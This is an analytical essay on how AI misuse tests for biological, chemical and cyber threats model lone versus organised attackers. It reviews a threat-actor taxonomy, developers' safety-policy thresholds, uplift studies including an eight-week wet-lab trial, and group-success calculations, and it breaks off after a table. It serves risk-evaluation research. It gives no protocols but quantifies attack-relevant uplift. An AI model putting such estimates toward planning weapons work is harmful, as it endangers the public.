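# Multi-session, multi-person tests of AI misuse by organised groups

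## Who are organisationally enabled adversaries, and what do current tests assume?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test how much they could help someone planning serious harm. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testers cannot recruit real terrorists or criminals, so any test with human participants needs stand-ins, and the choice of stand-in determines which attackers the result applies to. A biology student working alone for an afternoon is a fair stand-in for one type of attacker. But developers also worry about groups whose members split the work, keep at it for months, and carry on after setbacks or when someone leaves.

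An *organisationally enabled adversary* is a malicious actor whose capability comes partly from specialised roles, continuity, shared knowledge and parallel work. The rest may come from clever members, money or a good laboratory, which a person without colleagues could also have. *Organisational capacity* is the degree to which an actor's human network allows coordination, specialisation and sustained effort. If testers mostly study one person at a time, often in one sitting, they may underestimate what groups can do with AI.

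### Red-team exercises and uplift studies

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts misuse testing into three methods: automated assessments, red-team exercises and uplift studies. In automated assessments, evaluators give the model questions or multi-step tasks without any human participants. One well-known example consists of 322 questions about laboratory virology. Red-team exercises and uplift studies do involve people, so evaluators must decide how many take part and for how long.

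Red-teaming comes from military and cybersecurity practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts or insiders who deliberately attack their own organisation, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a "blue team" defends. When the target is an AI model, experts play the adversary and try to get dangerous help from it. Usually no control group attempts the same work without the AI, and the result is an expert judgement. For instance, Anthropic's red-teaming of Claude Opus 4.6 gave the impression that the model multiplies a researcher's efforts but doesn't produce truly novel insights. Such judgements are useful, but as Zhang notes, they depend a good deal on who the experts were and what they had to work with.

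A red team can have several members and still simulate only lone attackers. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, describes a four-step workflow in which testers hypothesise risks, design a strategy, attack the model and propose fixes. Academics often do the first step alone. Outside contractors negotiate their plans with developers and clients, whose priorities narrow the scope. All of this describes how the testers organise their own work. Ten testers who each spend an afternoon looking for their own weak spot in a model are simulating ten lone attackers rather than a coordinated group.

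An *uplift study* is an experiment in which researchers give the same task to people who have the AI and people who do not. Each set of participants is an *arm* of the experiment, and the difference in performance between them is the *uplift*. Zhang's example is a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices who had only ordinary internet search.

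That number is useful because the control arm shows what the AI added. But it can't be assumed to generalise, because answering knowledge questions is very different from running a project, and the results of uplift studies depend on the participants, the hours allowed and the tasks set. Zhang adds that the people who rely on these studies for release decisions often lack a clear understanding of when a given study stops applying.

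The 2018 report had already raised part of this problem. Its open questions included what skills it takes to undermine AI systems, how those skills are distributed, and how the answers should shape the adversary that a red team imagines. These questions are about individual skill. Zhang's paper has a separate scale for how skilled people work together.

### Five tiers of organisation

Zhang wants evaluators to describe the imagined adversary in a *threat actor profile* before they run the test. He compares the profile to the plans that researchers in medicine and economics file before a trial so that they cannot choose a flattering analysis after seeing the data. The profile has six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each attribute has four or five tiers,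 from which the evaluator picks one tier or a range.

These are the tiers for organisational capacity.

| Tier | Headcount | Property the tier adds | What the actor can manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siloed | One person, or a cluster of up to 4 | None: everyone covers every function | Whatever that person or cluster can hold |
| Group | About 4 to 12 | Informal leadership | Possibly a single operation, without fixed roles |
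| Specialized | 12 to 30 | Defined roles, with a few people who coordinate | Work divided by function |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command and a formal hierarchy | Sustained campaigns, recovery from failure, the beginnings of long-term research and development |
| Institutional | 100 or more | Knowledge management, so that memory outlasts any one member | Several lines of work in parallel and sustained advanced research |

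Zhang took most of the scale from earlier research on terrorist organisations, which has no counterpart to his top tier.

A group's headcount and its properties can place it in different tiers. A cluster of four fits both of the bottom tiers by number, and five people with fixed roles belong to the Group tier by headcount but to the Specialized tier by structure. Zhang states that the criteria within each attribute do not overlap, which is true of the properties but not quite true of the numbers. The properties look like the better guide, because Zhang includes the attribute to capture what structure allows people to do. Recruiting teams of five therefore doesn't settle which tier they represent. Without instructions they resemble a small informal group, but if the experimenter assigns each member a function, they start to resemble a higher tier.

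He justifies the attribute by arguing that a larger organisation with distinct roles can specialise its labour, keep going after failures, pass on what it has learned and run several efforts at once. A single person or small cluster cannot, however skilled. Organisational capacity therefore limits what an actor can attempt, and an evaluator who looks only at technical skill may miss that limit. He concludes that single-session, single-actor tests "may underrepresent" organised adversaries.

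Zhang claims only that such tests may have this gap. He does not estimate its size or claim that every such test has one. His paper is a master's capstone, submitted at Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University, in June 2026. He reviewed the literature, built the taxonomy and argued for the claim, but he did not recruit teams or compare scores. He assessed the taxonomy's quality himself, using a published checklist. The claim is therefore a plausible hypothesis that has to be tested with other people's evidence.

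He credits earlier work for the idea that numbers and roles matter. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, sorted possible thieves of AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) into five classes, taking into account headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. Their second-lowest class is a single person proficient in information security who has a few weeks and up to $10,000. Cybersecurity analysts also have a standard vocabulary for describing attackers, with seven roles that include director, malware author and sponsor. Network defenders evidently take it for granted that attackers divide their labour, but evaluators of AI misuse have been slower to specify that division.

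### Whom developers name in their safety policies

Most large developers publish policies that set capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. Zhang copied out every description of a threat actor in the CBRN and cyber sections of twelve developers' policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Some companies describe groups, others describe individuals or grade actors by skill or budget, and a few don't describe any actor.

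Anthropic is one of the companies that name groups. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the version Zhang read, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, for novel weapons, gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example.

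Anthropic has since dropped that phrase. It revised the threshold on 26 May 2026, with the stated aim of tracking the threat better, and the current wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July. The threshold is now met if "a well-resourced team" could use the model to complete work, from design to deployment, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes.

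This is a bigger change than the different adjectives suggest, because the new threshold describes a team in which the model fills one specialist role and other people do everything else. An evaluator can still test the specialist's part separately by having one expert judge the model's output, but a lone participant cannot show whether the rest of a team could use that output. In the terms of Zhang's taxonomy, Anthropic has specified the money and prior knowledge, but not the number of people, their roles or how long they work.

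Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* goes further in considering groups, at least for chemical and biological weapons, where all three levels of threat involve more than one attacker. The first level concerns "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill, the second a well-resourced group of highly skilled people, and the third a group with extensive resources. The cyber section mentions teams to indicate how difficult a task is, rather than to describe the attacker. One scenario there concerns software flaws that human expert teams would need a month or more to find.

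OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, leans towards individuals. Its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Novices can work together, but the definition doesn't require it. The wording is mixed, though, as Zhang found "an expert", "terrorists", "professional hackers" and "unilateral actors" elsewhere in the framework. The document is old for this field, but OpenAI was still judging its models' cyber capabilities against the High and Critical levels in August 2026.

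Other companies in the survey more plainly describe individuals. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and the Emirati company G42 to an individual with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft grades its actors by skill. Magic, a small developer of coding models, gives one of the most complete profiles, describing an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, apparently working alone. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no threat actor in either field.

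For Google, Zhang used version 3.0, although Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) had come out four days before his cut-off date. The newer version changes little on this point. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google added a second CBRN level for less severe harm, and both levels concern "low- to medium-resourced actors". This wording describes actors by their resources, which does not distinguish a wealthy individual from a cell of thirty people with the same budget.

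A company can name "small cells" in a policy threshold and still test only novices working alone. The harm from this mismatch depends partly on how the company uses the result. RAND (2026) argues that different actors call for different defences against AI-enabled biological attacks. Cutting off key materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state programme is harder to stop, and higher costs or a greater chance of detection may do more to discourage it. A developer that tests for the individual while worrying about the group could therefore choose the wrong safeguard as well as misjudge the danger.

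There are already signs that current tests struggle to rule out misuse by organised groups. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

### One person or several, one session or many

Two of Zhang's six attributes, organisational capacity and time horizon, directly affect how an evaluator sets up a test. Splitting each into two levels gives a grid with four cells. A *session* here is one continuous period of work on the test task, and participants in a multi-session test carry their work over from one session to the next.

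| | One session | Many sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | A participant works alone for a few hours and stops. This is the common design. | The same participant returns over days or weeks, with notes and earlier mistakes to draw on. |
| **Several people** | A team shares out the work of a single sitting. | A team runs a project over weeks, with handovers, setbacks and accumulated knowledge. |

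Zhang works through two sample profiles, neither of which belongs in the top left cell. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who has access to a shared university laboratory and works alone for one to six months. The other is an informally led criminal group of five that wants quick money and has a time horizon of no more than a week, though Zhang would still give it several sessions. He points out that describing both as moderately capable actors would hide the differences that should shape the two tests.

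The full organisationally enabled adversary belongs at the bottom right. A team that meets once can divide its labour, but it will have little time to fail, recover and pass on a lesson to a new member. The definition includes this kind of continuity.

Suppose a laboratory compares lone participants who had a day with teams of five who had a month, and finds that the teams did far better. The teams had more people, more time and many more total hours of work. The laboratory cannot tell which of these produced the result unless it also fills in at least one of the other two cells, lone participants with a month or teams with a day, and even then it has to keep track of the hours.

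The grid is also coarse, because "several people" covers everything from three friends to an institution of a hundred. Putting people in a room together does not guarantee that they will organise, either. Five participants might all start on the same part of the problem instead of dividing the work between them.

### Two things that "understate" can mean

The claim that lone-participant tests understate the danger from groups combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that these tests understate groups' *absolute capability*, which is how well an actor performs with the AI, regardless of what it could have done without it. The second is that they understate *uplift*, which is the difference the AI makes to that performance.

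An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a lone person has a 10% chance of completing a difficult task, and access to an AI model raises this to 20%. A team attempting the same task has a 40% chance without the model and 50% with it.

| | Lone person | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 10% | 40% |
| Success with AI | 20% | 50% |
| Uplift, in percentage points | 10 | 10 |
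| Success with AI divided by success without | 2 | 1.25 |

An evaluator who tests only lone people, and takes their 20% success rate with the AI as the measure of danger, badly understates absolute capability, because the team succeeds 50% of the time with the AI and 40% without it. The evaluator's estimate of uplift in percentage points is still right for the team, since the AI adds 10 points in both cases. But saying that the model doubles an attacker's chances overstates its effect on the team, because it doubles the lone person's chances, from 10% to 20%, but multiplies the team's by only 1.25.

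A fourth measure is the proportional reduction in failures, and by this measure the team gains more. The model cuts the lone person's failure rate from 90% to 80%, a reduction of one ninth, and the team's from 60% to 50%, a reduction of one sixth. The same hypothetical case gives different answers under different measures, so anyone who says that tests understate the threat from groups needs to say which quantity they mean and on what scale.

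Zhang's reasons mainly concern absolute capability. Groups can specialise, recover from failure and work in parallel with or without an AI model, so his argument gives grounds to expect the team's column to start higher, but no particular reason to think that the model adds more to a team than to a person. It could add less, since a group that already includes a good specialist has less use for an imitation of one. It could also add more, if more people can act on more of the model's suggestions. Zhang comes close to separating absolute capability from what the model adds when he writes that evaluators with different adversaries in mind are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". In the example, that zero is 10% for the lone person and 40% for the team.

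In a test of absolute capability, if one person working alone succeeds with the model's help, a group could in principle succeed too by giving that person the whole job. If the person fails, a group might still succeed. Zhang quotes a broader version of this point that the machine learning professor David Krueger made to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. Krueger said that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe".

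A developer's threshold determines which of the two quantities matters. Meta defines its weapons thresholds by how much uplift a model provides. OpenAI's threshold for novices also concerns uplift, since it depends on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons is closer to absolute capability because it depends on what a well-resourced team could accomplish from end to end with the model, though it still uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline. A good uplift study of individual novices therefore provides direct evidence about whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold, but leaves most of the question open for Anthropic's.

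## What changes when a test runs for weeks instead of one session?

Giving a lone participant weeks instead of hours makes them more like the attackers that developers worry about. It also isolates the effect of time, because the participant still works alone. But in an uplift study, the group without the AI also gets the extra weeks to learn, try again and fix mistakes, so participants can achieve more in a longer test without the measured uplift being any larger.

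### What people do with more time

The simplest benefit of a longer test is that participants have time to get used to the setting. Zhang points out that they may spend the first part of a test finding their way around instead of working. Half an hour of this takes up a quarter of a two-hour session but almost none of a month. An evaluator who allows too little time may blame the model for a slow start caused more by an unfamiliar laboratory or unfamiliar software.

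Over several weeks, participants learn the basics of the field, improve their manual skills, and find out which questions get useful answers from a model. They can also retry a procedure that fails, but they may fail again unless someone works out what went wrong and changes the procedure.

Some steps are slow no matter who does them. Cells take days to grow, and a sample sent away for analysis may not come back until the next day. In a one-session test, the evaluator has to leave such steps out or hand over a finished intermediate product. In a longer test, participants can do something else while they wait, and they have to plan so that one delay doesn't hold up everything. Zhang mentions that a patient attacker can also do reconnaissance and wait for favourable conditions. Both would be hard to imitate in a laboratory.

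### The control arm gets the extra time too

Repeated attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with it, and that earlier failures don't affect later attempts. These are the chances of at least one success.

| Attempts allowed | Without AI | With AI | Uplift, in percentage points | Success with AI divided by success without |
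|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 24 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 | 1.1 |

As the test goes from one attempt to twenty, success rises from 20% to 99% among people with the AI and from 10% to 88% among people without it. The uplift barely changes, from 10 points to 11, and the ratio between the two success rates falls from 2 to 1.1. An evaluator who looks only at people with the AI could easily conclude that the short test missed most of the danger, when it missed most of the absolute capability but little of the uplift.

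Longer tests don't always shrink uplift. In the middle rows, uplift in percentage points more than doubles between one attempt and five before it falls again. And if a task is so hard that nobody in either arm can finish it in a day, a one-day test will show no uplift, however useful the model is. The evaluator would have to run a longer test to find out whether the model helps.

Real attempts also depend on each other. Someone who misunderstands the task will keep failing for the same reason, so their tenth attempt is little more likely to succeed than their first. If the model can diagnose failures, people who use it should improve faster than the table suggests, but if the model caused the misunderstanding, extra attempts may not help much. We can't determine by calculation which of these happens in practice.

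### How long real attackers take

To decide how long a test should run, an evaluator needs some idea of how long attackers spend on their projects. Zhang's taxonomy has a five-tier scale for this called the time horizon, which covers the whole period in which an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation. He based the tiers on one dataset about terrorist plots and another about computer intrusions.

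The terrorism data come from a 2017 analysis by Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse of American cases between 1980 and 2016. Only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable timing data. In those, about 5% of plots took less than a day to plan, and one in five took ten days or less. A quarter took up to 20 days, half took up to 95, and a quarter took 286 or more, with 98% ending within three years. Zhang gives the interquartile range (the middle half of cases) as 20 to about 95 days, but by his own quartiles it is roughly 20 to 285.

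For cyberattacks, he used the 2026 edition of M-Trends, an annual report by the security company Mandiant. It gives *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices. The median in 2025 was 14 days.

| Tier | Time horizon | Share of intrusions with this dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 24 hours | About 42%, together with tier 2 |
| 2 | One to seven days | See tier 1 |
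| 3 | Eight to 30 days | 20% |
| 4 | One to six months | 27% |
| 5 | Six months or more | About 12% |

The two medians, 95 days for terrorists and 14 for hackers, measure different phases, so they don't show that hackers work faster. The terrorism data cover preparation before an attack, while dwell time starts only once the intruder has broken in. Hackers may spend weeks choosing a target and building tools, but this leaves few traces, so it isn't counted. Dwell time also ends when the defenders notice the intruder, so it depends on their alertness as well as on the attacker's plans. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both datasets as rough proxies. Neither was designed to describe attackers who use AI, and he kept the two shortest tiers separate because AI might shorten these timelines.

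These durations are in calendar days, which is a further problem for a test designer because a 95-day plot could involve full-time work or a few evenings. A test plan therefore has to state both calendar time, which determines how many slow steps fit into a project, and working hours, which determine how much anyone can learn and try.

Even with these caveats, the data suggest that a single afternoon is a poor default length for a test. If the terrorism figures are even roughly right, only about one plot in twenty took less than a day to develop.

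### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Most published tests have asked people for written answers. OpenAI's January 2024 biology study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, is a well-known early example. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, place it among studies of text-based planning and information retrieval. Participants in such studies don't have to keep cells alive from one week to the next.

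By early 2025, written tests had become hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

Hong and colleagues tested this in a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to a group with internet access only and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. The trial ran from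 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

It comes to 156 working hours, or about four working weeks. That places it in the fourth of Zhang's time-horizon tiers, though still shorter than most of the terrorist plots with usable dates.

The researchers gave participants five proxy tasks, harmless exercises that need the same kinds of skill as building a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task had a goal but no instructions, so participants had to work out a procedure and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. If they got stuck on one, they could usually switch to another, although they had to pass some tasks before starting others.

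Participants worked alone. The researchers blocked email and messaging, let participants read online forums but not post on them, and prohibited study outside the sessions. This is a clear case of testing one person over many sessions.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The table gives success rates for each task, some calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

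| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (measuring small volumes) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
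| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is cell culture (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was significant.

The bottom row is the headline result, and I would be wrong to lean on it much, since only nine people finished.

 

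Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The subject experts and practised forecasters surveyed for a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high. So few participants succeeded in either arm that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer periods, so even eight weeks may have been too short for novices working alone.

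Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, chosen after the trial, gets more out of the data. The model estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part for a risk assessment, because it makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices unlikely, at least for these tasks.

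The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning. For each task, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. The steps overlap as evidence, though, because a person who reaches step five has usually passed the four before it. Some early steps are also easy, such as reporting a start or requesting materials, even the wrong ones. The results are therefore good evidence that AI helped novices get started, but weaker evidence that it would have enabled them to finish with another month.

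### Where the extra weeks helped, and where they didn't

The effect of time in both arms is clearest in cell culture. The estimated median time to success was 31 days with AI and 45 days without it. Averaged over the whole trial, including people who never succeeded, the advantage was about six days. People with AI needed a median of three attempts, compared with four for people without it.

A month into the trial, about half of the AI arm had succeeded. The internet arm took another two weeks to reach the same point, so AI partly substituted for extra time on this task. The internet arm was still behind when the trial ended, and nobody knows whether more time would have closed the gap.

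In the control arm, 55% of novices learned to keep cells alive to the required standard using only the internet and repeated practice, although biologists have traditionally learned such skills from a mentor. Hong and colleagues call this baseline much higher than anticipated, which is a little odd because their own planning figure was 53%. A baseline this high leaves less room for a model to improve the success rate.

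The pipetting results suggest the same pattern, but less strongly. The two arms finished only about four percentage points apart. The median number of attempts needed was five with AI and eight without, but this difference was not significant. If it is real, a test that allowed only a few tries would have made the AI look more useful than a test with unlimited tries did.

For molecular cloning, by contrast, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models frequently suggested wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants with AI seem to have noticed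 this, because between the second week and the eighth they lost some of their belief that it was helping. Over the same period, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. A one-session test could not have detected these changes.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, supports this account. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A more accurate model could therefore raise uplift even if the test were no longer, provided that bad advice was one of the barriers. Another common explanation for the weak result is *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing and that text conveys badly. If that were the only barrier, better models would not help much, and novices would mainly need more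 practice.

Newer models seem to give more accurate advice. Rodriguez and colleagues show accuracy rising between mid-2025 and 2026, with an example in which an older model recommends the wrong fragments and assembly method and a 2026 model recommends the right ones. But it would take a new trial to establish whether better advice leads more novices to succeed at the bench. Active Site planned one, and Hindustan Times reported that its results were due later in 2026. The figures from the first trial apply to mid-2025 models.

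The same newspaper article describes a test of newer models with experts. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level biologists work much faster and write better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail. A written test ends with the protocol, so only a longer test could show whether the experts would have found the error after seeing the experiment fail in a laboratory or spent weeks on a bad plan.

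### A much larger effect at the computer

The largest uplift in this area comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang of the taxonomy). It gave people up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, which is long for a written test. The fourfold figure for novices' accuracy comes from this study, and the exact ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

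Ten participants without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI.

Over the two months, the ten participants answered separate questions. They could get better at using the models, but they did not have to recover from a failed experiment or build on a result from the previous week. For studying organised attackers, this was closer to many short tests than to one multi-session project. The 13-hour tasks are a better example of sustained work, though 13 hours is less than a tenth of the hours in the Active Site trial.

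Zhang and colleagues also compared novices who had AI with experts who did not, and the novices did better on three of four sets of questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so more time could reduce their disadvantage. On one test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on it without any human. The novices evidently got much less out of the models than they could have, and more practice might narrow that gap. This suggests that short tests of people with AI can understate what those people could eventually do.

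Comparing 4.16 with Active Site's 1.4 can't show whether uplift fades as tests get longer, because the two studies differed in more than length. One measured correct answers and the other measured physical work, with different participants and different definitions of success. A difference in models is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since both studies used models of much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Within each study, the arms differed in access to AI, not in the time allowed. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give the same task to four arms, with and without AI over a short and a long period, and see whether the gap between the AI and non-AI arms changes with the length of the test.

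Zhang and colleagues collected data that could help with this within a single study. At regular intervals, they asked participants for their best guess and how confident they were, partly to find the point at which AI stops helping. An evaluator can use records like these to estimate what the results of a shorter test would have been without running one. The estimate is imperfect because people who know they have 13 hours may pace themselves differently from people who have one.

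### More time for the model

A model working on its own can also do more if evaluators let it run for longer. They usually limit the run with a *token budget*, a cap on how much text the model may process and produce, measured in word fragments called tokens. A larger budget lets the model take more steps, check its work and retry after a failure, much as extra sessions do for a person.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that larger token budgets were associated with higher success rates on cyber tasks. Zhang, who reports the finding, interprets it to mean that earlier evaluations with small budgets systematically underestimated what attackers could do with a model's help. He treats this as an effect of money rather than time, because a well-funded group can buy more tokens.

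This is a finding about absolute capability, because it has no control arm of people attempting the same tasks without AI. It also does not imply that people get further simply by using more tokens. In the Active Site trial, total use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens per participant, and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The trial did not assign people to use more or less, so struggling participants may have asked more questions. But a model working through a cyber task can often test its own next step, whereas a novice at a bench has to carry out the advice by hand and may not recognise when it is wrong.

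Evaluators planning a test over several weeks need to set the token budget and the number of sessions together. If the cap is low, participants may use up their tokens long before the test ends.

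## When does a group achieve more than its members working alone?

If five people each have a 10% chance of success at a task, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them succeeds, provided their failures are unrelated. One person making five such attempts has the same chance. Adding people who work at the same time can therefore replace some of the extra weeks one person would need. But group members also have to agree on a plan, tell each other what they know, and notice when one of them has the answer. Psychologists have studied these gains and losses since the 1930s, mostly by giving students puzzles to solve without AI.

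### Potential and process loss

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner set out the standard account of group performance in a 1966 article and a 1972 book. In his account, a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus its *process loss*. Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made perfect use of its members. Process loss is the shortfall when people duplicate each other's work, wait for each other or follow the wrong person's advice. It also includes the effect of *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

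A group's potential depends on how the task combines its members' contributions. In an *additive* task the contributions add up, as when people load boxes into a van. In a *disjunctive* task one success is enough, as when one person solves a puzzle for the whole group. In a *conjunctive* task everyone must succeed. Climbers on one rope, for instance, can go no faster than the slowest climber.

| Task type | What sets the group's potential | Five people who would each succeed half the time |
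|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Five times one person's average output |
| Disjunctive | The best member | 97% chance of success |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | 3% chance of success |

The same five people are almost certain to succeed at one kind of task and to fail at another. *Task performance*, the University of Oregon's teaching notes on Steiner's types, adds that in a disjunctive task the group has to recognise its best member, or that person's answer is wasted. In a conjunctive task, the notes say, it helps if the group can divide the work and match people to the parts that suit them.

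A long project usually combines these types of task. Reading a large literature is additive, and finding a method that works is disjunctive. Keeping a secret is conjunctive, because one careless member can expose everyone. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, a group of five has a 77% chance and a group of thirty only 21%. A bigger group can therefore be better at the lab work and still be more likely to fail overall.

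### The chance that at least one person succeeds

For a disjunctive task, the potential is easy to calculate. Call one person's chance of success *p*, so that their chance of failure is 1 − *p*. If *k* people work separately and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Lorge and Solomon (1955) used this formula in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* to reinterpret a famous 1932 experiment by the psychologist Marjorie Shaw. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Each puzzle involved moving people or objects under restrictive rules, such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. Shaw concluded that groups were much better at such problems,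 and attributed this to the interaction between their members.

| Puzzle | Solved by individuals | Solved by groups | What the formula predicts for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Moving discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

For the first and third puzzles, the groups did only a little better than the formula predicts, and with five groups the difference could easily be luck. A group of four may have succeeded more often simply because it was more likely to include someone who could solve the puzzle. Lorge and Solomon rejected this explanation for the missionaries puzzle, where they put the probability of a gap that large at about 3%.

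All 21 people who tried the missionaries puzzle alone failed, but that doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. The formula predicts that groups of any size will fail if that rate is zero. But if it were 13%, a sample of 21 people would still contain no successes about one time in twenty, and groups of four would succeed about 43% of the time. A small test in which every individual fails is therefore poor evidence about groups, even before considering anything that teamwork might add.

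### When different people can do different parts

The formula so far requires one person to solve the whole problem. But many tasks have stages, and a group can succeed if one member completes the first stage and another completes the second. There is some sign of this in Shaw's data. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, but none of the five groups did, presumably because at least one member of each group saw the right move.

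If a task has several independent stages, and *p*_j is one person's chance of completing stage *j*, the group's chance of completing that stage is 1 − (1 − *p*_j)^*k*. The group has to get through every stage, so its chance of finishing is the product:

P(group) = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*k*] × [1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*] × … and so on for each stage.

Each stage is a disjunctive task, meaning the group can complete it if any one member can. But the group must complete every stage, so the stages together work like a conjunctive task.

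The table below applies the formula to the three core tasks of the Active Site trial, in which novices worked alone for eight weeks. Only the one-person success rates for each task come from the trial. The other figures, including the whole bottom row, are calculations that Hong and colleagues did not make.

| | Internet, 1 person | Internet, 3 people | Internet, 5 people | AI, 1 person | AI, 3 people | AI, 5 people |
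|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 91.0% | 98.2% | 68.8% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 45.7% | 63.9% | 15.6% | 39.8% | 57.1% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 31.5% | 46.8% | 18.2% | 45.2% | 63.3% |
| All three (product) | 1.2% | 13.1% | 29.3% | 2.0% | 17.5% | 36.1% |
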